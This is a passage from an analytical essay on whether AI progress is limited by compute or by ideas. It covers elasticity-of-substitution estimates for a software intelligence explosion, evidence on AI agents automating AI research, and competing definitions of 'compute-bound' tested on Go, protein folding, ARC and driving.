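| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9×10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | network design | 4×10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | keeps training stable | 1.4×10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | speeds up part of the Transformer | 6.2×10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | spreads training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

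The Transformer, which accounts for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, was developed in experiments on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Those experiments used about one twelve-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, in many cases because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some of the nine, such as ZeRO, still needed a lot of hardware.

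Barnett also estimates that capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, or restricting researchers to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

However, ideas are getting more expensive to develop. Among innovations that required more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If that continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, more than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

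These figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and most later work to confirm that an idea still helps in large models. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner. The estimates therefore don't measure the total compute used to find the ideas or the minimum needed to find them.

### Experiments and thinking

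Economists often treat AI research as a process with two inputs, experiments and thinking, and combine them in this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The constant a sets how much weight experiments get, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other.

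Suppose a is 0.5, r is −0.2, and K stays at 1 because nobody buys more hardware. The formula becomes Y = [0.5 + 0.5L^(−0.2)]^(−5). As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make progress only 32 times faster, because they would all be waiting for experiments. Other values of r give very different results:

| Thinking (L) | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
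|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

At r = −0.1, the ceiling is 1,024. At r = 0, the formula becomes √(KL) and there is no ceiling. With a positive r, thinking can replace experiments altogether. The columns barely differ after a tenfold increase in thinking, so a laboratory that had seen only that much growth would struggle to tell which column applied to it.

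The ceiling is also sensitive to a. With r at −0.2, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 411, and raising a to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 6.

A ceiling applies only while the hardware stays fixed. Doubling both K and L doubles Y whatever r is, and a developer can buy both, since AI systems' thinking also runs on chips. So even if r is negative, more compute can still produce insight, but the developer has to pay for experiments as well as for thinking. The value of r matters most for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on existing hardware.

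### Attempts to estimate r

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, reviews the argument that compute will limit AI progress. Economists' estimates of the substitution parameter in other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling of between 2 and 100 times the present pace of AI progress. Epoch AI has used an estimate of about −0.4 from US manufacturing, which would put the ceiling at roughly six times the present pace.

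Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate r for AI research using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If laboratories can easily replace thinking with compute, they should have bought far more compute per employee as a result.

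Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu got an r of about 0.6, which means there is no ceiling on what extra thinking can add. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which grew enormously over the same years. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead, they found that laboratories could hardly substitute between thinking and experiments, so extra thinking would add almost nothing without more experiments.

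The data are too weak to choose between these results. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the result for large experiments. When they calculated compute prices differently as a check, the more optimistic r fell from 0.6 to about −0.1, so even its sign is uncertain.

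### Davidson's objections

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries overstate how much of a bottleneck compute is. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Given time, companies reorganise to make better use of extra workers, so long-run estimates of r tend to be closer to zero. Davidson suggests fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

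He also thinks the ceilings are too low. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software, so he finds it implausible that they would speed up progress less than tenfold. He bases this on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. His best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, compute would hardly hold back the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later.

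One reader replied that the formula gives absurd answers from other starting points. Because it treats the two inputs alike, it implies that modern chips would make research only a few times faster at a company whose only computer was a man with an abacus. The ceiling of 32 likewise depends on the assumption that experiments and thinking are equally important at the margin today, which nobody has established.

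Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Critics answer that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training run, and that this number doesn't grow. Davidson points out that it has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. But much of the measured improvement may have come from using a few old ideas at larger scale rather than from a steady supply of new ones, which would weaken Davidson's reply.

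### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, so doubling A raises capability as much as doubling T. In their extreme alternative, capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing without more training compute, so a million AI researchers could produce excellent algorithms that there isn't enough compute to use.

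Some ideas only work at scale. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas are worth keeping.

But the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Compute was growing quickly, so they had good reason to look for methods that would benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems working on a fixed amount of compute might look for different methods, as some university groups already do.

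The newsletter's author expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but gives about a 15% chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year. Davidson gives 10–40% for a similar outcome, so their forecasts differ less than their arguments do.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI contributes enough to its own development to keep progress accelerating without more people or hardware. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. AI's contribution is therefore enough if each point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort, because 15% more effort eventually raises the score by about another point.

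Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

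The threshold is as uncertain as the gain, because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and a fourfold gain would exceed it. However, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% a point, which is below the threshold under either assumption.

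Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

A more direct test is to spend more on compute for AI agents and see whether they find more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and further spending on it kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better model or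 a different problem might give another result.

### What agents can do now

Agents have become very good at carrying out research that someone else has specified. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and had nearly saturated that test fifteen months later.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured this on its own work, and its own models did the ratings. The index also measures the amount of work done rather than the progress that results, so if that 26% is mostly routine engineering, research as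 a whole could speed up much less than the figure suggests. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could complete a whole research project. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own reasoning and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

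Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents left more than half of their reasoning budget unused, so lack of compute doesn't explain the failure. The agents' early hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

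Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to compare them with. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models have since been overtaken, so the result describes mid-2026 agents, not a lasting limit.

### Carrying out research and choosing what to study

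Even in this test, the agents worked on questions they were given. A researcher choosing a question must judge whether the answer would matter, whether anyone can find it with the available methods, and when to give up. Developers can train a model to speed up code because they can time the code to see whether the model succeeded, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

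Models are improving at smaller decisions of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. But choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a project, because someone has already set the goal.

Kirgis and colleagues see one way to use compute to improve more of this judgement. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could train agents to satisfy them, much as they train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. But the reviewers in this experiment reviewed no good papers, so their rejections may show only that they are strict.

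Chan and colleagues expect fast feedback to help most in AI research, where agents can test a change on a computer. In fields such as biology, progress may depend more on slow, expensive experiments in the real world. An AI system that found a better way to train robots would similarly need to test it on real robots before anyone could rely on it.

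## Whether a domain can be called compute-bound before it is solved

Researchers worked out what had held back Go and protein structure prediction by studying the systems that succeeded. A company choosing between more chips and more robot demonstrations needs to know in advance which of them its field lacks. People who say that unsolved fields are only waiting for more compute usually rely on an argument with three steps:

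1. The domains that machines have mastered fell after large increases in compute.
2. Compute was therefore what those domains lacked.
3. Unsolved domains will therefore fall too, once they get enough compute.

### From past successes to unsolved fields

Compute grew enormously before domains were solved, but this proves little, because it also grew enormously in fields that remain unsolved. Suppose that a hundred fields each get a thousand times more compute over twenty years, and that researchers solve ten of them. Success followed the increase in only a tenth of the fields, but anyone who looks only at those ten will think that more compute always works.

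Even fields that were eventually solved had long periods when faster computers didn't help much. Hassabis (2024) describes the years before AlphaFold 1 as "not much progress made for a decade" on a slide in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. On the ARC puzzles, base models gained about five points while growing 50,000-fold. Accounts of Sutton's bitter lesson tend to leave out such periods. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, for example, illustrates the lesson with language processing and computer vision, both successes.

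The second step assumes that if a field needed compute, compute was all it lacked. Deep Blue needed its speed to beat Kasparov, but its designers had also spent a year adding chess knowledge. Showing that a field lacked only compute requires reaching the target by adding compute while keeping the method fixed. Schaeffer's team came close to this with the checkers databases, which it finished on bigger computers after a pause of several years.

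Progress in Go came partly from improving simulations without increasing their number. *MoGo*, by Gelly, Wang and colleagues, describes a program that played 70,000 simulated games before each move. When the moves in those games were uniformly random, the program won 46.9% of its matches against an older program, GNU Go. The team then made the simulated moves more sensible, and by November 2006 the program was winning 81% with the same number of simulations, a gain of about 270 Elo. Each improved simulation may have taken more computation, so this wasn't a perfectly controlled test.

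The claim that a domain is compute-bound is hard to test if people apply the label only afterwards. They can call any solved domain compute-bound and say that any unsolved one needs more compute. People who credit progress to new ideas can avoid being proved wrong in the same way, by calling almost any change of method the missing insight. A forecast can be proved wrong only if it specifies a method, a budget, a target and a date.

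Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, came close to making such a forecast for Go. In *Cracking Go* (2007), he proposed to beat the best players by brute force, as his team had done in chess. According to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, he expected that within a decade engineers could build a special-purpose computer a million times more powerful than Deep Blue. He also proposed two algorithms to shrink the search, one to rule out many moves without looking at each and another to reuse conclusions from one line of play in another. A passage quoted in insideHPC's *Honestly, is nothing sacred?* (2007) puts the required speed at a trillion positions a second, but calls that figure a "gut feeling".

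AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, within the decade Hsu had predicted, but it relied on learned networks instead of brute force. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran about 4,000 simulations a second, a 250-millionth of Hsu's figure, though each simulation took far more arithmetic. Hsu was about right on the date, so anyone who judged his prediction by the date alone would have counted AlphaGo as a success for his theory, even though a different method reached the goal first.

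Forecasters who distrusted brute force were no better at predicting when computers would succeed. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that experts had expected computers to need at least another ten years to beat an elite Go professional.

### Four definitions

People who call a field compute-bound may mean any of four things. In the table, P(m, C) is the performance of method m with compute C.

| Definition | A domain is compute-bound if | What a forecaster needs |
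|---|---|---|
| Historical | compute produced more than half of its past improvement | a record that separates compute from methods |
| Marginal | multiplying compute by k with the same method gives a known gain, P(m, kC) − P(m, C) | an experiment or a scaling law |
| Sufficiency | some known method reaches the target T within an affordable budget B, so P(m, B) ≥ T | a performance curve that holds as far as B |
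| Structural | it has a clear goal, a cheap verifier, and either a simulator or ample data | a description of the task |

The historical definition is hard to apply even to past progress. In the chess swap test, software's share of the progress was 36% or 77% depending on which change came first, and a regression can't separate the effects of two inputs that grew together. Even a correct share would be a poor guide to future progress, because a method that has improved for thirty years may be close to its limit.

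Developers can already check whether a domain meets the marginal definition, as Jones did for Hex and as language-model developers do routinely. But predictable gains may never add up to a solution. Suppose a program scores 50%, the next tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, and each further tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before. Every increase helps by a predictable amount, but the score never passes 60%. If the target is 70%, the domain is compute-bound by the marginal definition and insight-bound by the sufficiency definition.

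The structural definition requires no record of performance, so it is the only one of the four that a forecaster can apply to a field where nobody has a working method.

### Enumeration and the budget

A common objection is that "compute-bound" is trivially true of almost everything. Given enough time, a program can solve any finite game by working backwards from every possible ending. This method would work for Go, but Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ positions, and visiting each of them once at Hsu's trillion positions a second would take about 3×10¹⁵⁰ years.

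The same reasoning covers much more than games. A program could find the proof of any provable theorem by trying every string of symbols in order of length, and could solve an ARC puzzle by testing every short program against the examples. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Hassabis says that an average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes and that listing them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Picking out the right shape also requires an accurate energy formula, but with unlimited compute a program could calculate the energies from quantum mechanics.

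Without a specified compute budget, the label "compute-bound" excludes little except fields that lack observations. For example, calculation can't reveal what is blocking a road that nobody has visited. The label then puts Connect Four in the same class as perfect play in Go, so it doesn't help forecasters.

The sufficiency definition deals with this by requiring the compute to be affordable, but someone has to decide what counts as affordable. Beating Kasparov was compute-bound for IBM but insight-bound for someone with only a desktop computer. The budget has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise an advocate could raise it after each failure and never be proved wrong.

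How much people will spend on computing also depends on how much they value the result. OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, and it would hardly have used that much on an obscure problem of the same difficulty. Whether a problem is called compute-bound can therefore depend on its fame as well as its difficulty.

It is also unclear which compute to count toward a method's total. GraphCast and SimpleFold, for example, both learned from data that other programs had used a great deal of compute to produce. If we include all the failed experiments behind a method, its total may be many times higher.

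"Known method" is also vague, because most large projects involve some invention. Hsu called his plan brute force, but it needed two algorithms that nobody had shown to work in Go, and one of them had already given disappointing results in chess.

Despite these drawbacks, the sufficiency definition is the best of the four for judging claims about compute, because a claim that uses it must specify a target and can turn out to be wrong. Its main weakness in practice is that forecasters rarely have a performance curve that extends as far as the compute budget.

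### Verifier's law and Hassabis's criteria

Two lists of conditions make the structural definition specific. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but seconds to check. For other tasks, checking is the harder part. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

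Verifier's law, which Wei published in July 2025, holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will eventually master every easily verified task that is "possible to solve". By easy to verify, he means that a task has these properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
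- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei's explanation is that a network learns fastest when it can make many attempts and get useful information from each one. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. A typical problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

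Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a similar test in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He asks whether a program can practise a task, which means it must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. He compares this with the 1980s, when the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether somebody could write exact instructions for it.

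As evidence for his law, Wei points out that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that benchmarks without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, hard-to-verify tasks are missing from these benchmarks, and AI's success on them can't show how much verification matters.

The phrase "possible to solve" makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can say that any verifiable task still unsolved is impossible. For example, a computer can test a secret key to a well-encrypted message almost instantly, yet banks rely on nobody being able to find the right one. The task lacks Wei's last property, because a nearly correct key is no better than a random one. Wei says that averaging over many pass-or-fail examples can make up for this, but it can't when every attempt fails.

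A verifier also has to check the right thing. Alperen Keles argues that verification isn't enough as a general principle. He doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same software, because each has to decide what the software is for.

Hassabis listed three somewhat different conditions in his Nobel lecture: an enormous space of possible combinations to search, a clear measure to optimise, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Hassabis (2025) explains in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, a lecture at Cambridge, that the space is usually too large for brute force but may have a structure that a network can learn. The network can then guide the search towards the promising parts.

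The two lists give different results for protein structure prediction. Checking the predicted shape of a new protein can take a laboratory a year, so the task fails Wei's requirement that checking take seconds. It passes Hassabis's test because laboratories had already measured well over 100,000 structures, which a program could learn from. Wei does allow for answers prepared in advance, such as the answer key to a maths contest. An archive of known answers can therefore serve as a verifier during training, even where nobody can check a new answer quickly.

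Neither list can be used to predict when a field will be solved. Go has always had fixed rules and a clear winner, so it would have qualified as soon as computers existed. The lists identify fields where compute would help once somebody had a good method, but people took decades to find one for Go.

### Turning a question into a game

Some problems meet these conditions only after someone reformulates them. The best-known example is AlphaTensor, a system for finding faster ways to multiply tables of numbers, which DeepMind announced in 2022. The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 tables takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven, and splitting larger tables into blocks repeats the saving at every level.

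According to TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaTensor* (2022), DeepMind built AlphaTensor from its game-playing program AlphaZero, so it first had to turn multiplication into a game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move corresponds to one multiplication and subtracts a certain pattern from the array. The player tries to reduce every number to zero in as few moves as possible, and the moves of a finished game form a correct procedure for the calculation.

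*AlphaTensor, Taste, and the Scalability of AI*, an essay from that time, argues that designing this game was the hard part. Compute speeds up the search, but it doesn't help researchers find a good question or fit it to what the program can do. The essay calls this skill taste and concludes that it will be the bottleneck even if compute becomes free.

If that's right, the structural definition partly describes what researchers have already achieved. Hassabis's 2026 wording allows for this, since he asks whether a problem can be "described as or converted into" a search. A forecaster looking for fields that resemble games could easily have overlooked matrix multiplication. People had also supplied Strassen's idea of working in blocks, without which a method for multiplying small matrices would be much less useful.

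Readers discussing *AlphaTensor, Taste, and the Scalability of AI* raised two objections. One was that more compute lets researchers try more of everything, including ways of posing a problem. The other was that much of the work of posing problems is already routine, because engineers have standard ways to turn tasks such as captioning images into something a network can learn. A defender of the essay replied that nobody has a systematic way of deciding what to try.

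Another reader pointed out that a convenient version of a problem can leave out what matters. ImageNet suits neural networks because each picture has a single label, but driving and medical diagnosis were still difficult for programs years after they matched people on ImageNet.

The essay's argument is strongest for problems unlike any that researchers have reformulated before. In more familiar areas, researchers have standard methods for reformulating problems, and a machine could learn them.

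In October 2024 Hassabis told a press conference that people have to ask the question and develop the hypothesis, and that AI systems "can't do any of that", according to Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024). In the 2026 conversation he still called asking the right question the hardest part of science, and said AI systems certainly didn't have that kind of creativity yet.

Models have since taken over one kind of reformulation, translating mathematics into Lean. But Lean can't detect when the formal statement differs from the intended theorem, as happened with some of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release.

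Reformulating a problem is hard to train for, because the verifier exists only after the problem has been reformulated, and it can't check whether the new problem matches the old one. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* observes that models have improved steadily at proving theorems and coding but have lagged in long-term research taste. Anthropic found that a recent model often chose a better next step than its researchers did, which is evidence of progress, but people had already set the goal. There seems to be no public test in which a model starts from a vague question, designs the game and the scoring, and reaches a result that experts consider important.

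### Four fields judged at past dates

The table compares the definitions by applying them to four fields at a time when nobody knew the outcome. Each field has ten years and a budget of $100 million. The targets are to beat the best Go professionals without a handicap, to predict the structures of most single proteins with laboratory accuracy, to score 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and to drive more safely than people do everywhere people drive.

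"Yes" means that the field counts as compute-bound under the definition. This answer is right if the methods of that date later reached the target with more compute. Otherwise, "no" is right.

| Field and date | Historical | Marginal | Sufficiency | Structural | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2010 | No (right) | Yes (wrong) | No (right) | Yes (wrong) | New methods won in 2016 |
| Protein structure, 2018 | No (right) | Unknown | No (probably right) | Yes (wrong) | A new method succeeded in 2020 |
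| ARC-AGI-1, 2023 | No (right) | No (right) | No (probably right) | Yes (wrong) | A reasoning model passed in 2024 |
| Driving, 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | No (right) | No (right) | Driverless service in parts of some cities |

The verdicts on Go rest on evidence from the time. Historically, the largest recent gains had come from Monte Carlo tree search and from better simulated games. For the marginal definition, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had their program play against a copy of itself with half as many simulations. The last column converts their results on the full-size board into Elo:

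| Simulations per move for the weaker copy | Wins for the copy with twice as many | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

More compute still helped, but less and less. Even if each further doubling had added 60 points, a hundred times the compute would have added only about 400. Bourki and colleagues also note that gains against people are much smaller than gains against a copy of the same program.

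In some positions, extra compute made the program worse. In one, Black had already won a race between two groups of stones to capture each other, so the right move, which even a beginner could see, was to play elsewhere. The program played elsewhere every time with 1,000 simulations per move but only 58% of the time with 30,000. Adding expert knowledge of such races didn't fix the problem. In 2010 this was good evidence that the known method wouldn't be enough. Bourki and colleagues concluded that its main limitation was bias in the simulated games, which more computing power wouldn't remove.

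The verdicts on the other three fields are reconstructions, and knowing the outcome may have influenced them. For proteins, the "no" for sufficiency is based on AlQuraishi's view at the time that the field needed new concepts. Nobody had published a curve showing how AlphaFold 1 improved with compute, so the marginal definition cannot be applied. The field met the structural definition because it had a clear score and a large archive of known structures.

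ARC satisfies the structural definition because a program can test its proposed rule against each puzzle's examples. By 2023, larger language models had barely improved on ARC, and the winner of the 2020 contest had used a different approach. The "no" for sufficiency is disputable, because Berman's program-writing method scored 53.6% with an ordinary model in 2024. Someone who regarded writing and testing many programs as an existing method could argue that ARC was closer to compute-bound than it looked.

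Driving in 2015 had a fairly clear goal, but there was no quick way to verify success, because fatal crashes are so rare, and no simulator covered every situation on the road. These features suggest that driving was not compute-bound, but that verdict depends heavily on the target. It would have looked too pessimistic for safe driving in selected parts of a few cities, because Waymo achieved that.

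Sufficiency has the best record in the table, but the answer was "no" every time, so someone who knew nothing about the fields could have matched that record by always answering "no". A fair test would include fields where known methods did suffice. One candidate is the Deep Blue team's calculation in the 1990s of the speed needed to beat Kasparov, which was fairly accurate, though the team also had to add chess knowledge.

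The structural definition was wrong in three cases about how the targets would be reached, but it did identify which fields would reach them. Go, protein structure and ARC-AGI-1 satisfied it and all reached their targets within ten years, while driving didn't satisfy it and hasn't reached the wider target. That may matter more to an investor who doesn't care whether success comes from compute or ideas. However, Hassabis's list and Wei's law were published after Go and protein structure had been solved, so those two cases can't count as successful predictions.

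Four cases can't validate any of these rules. Random guessing would get all four yes-or-no verdicts right one time in sixteen, and if four rules were no better than random guessing, at least one would have a perfect record about 23% of the time. These cases are also well known partly because of how they turned out. Wei's expectation about the next few years could be a better test if somebody listed the qualifying problems now and agreed in advance that any still unsolved at the deadline would count against it.
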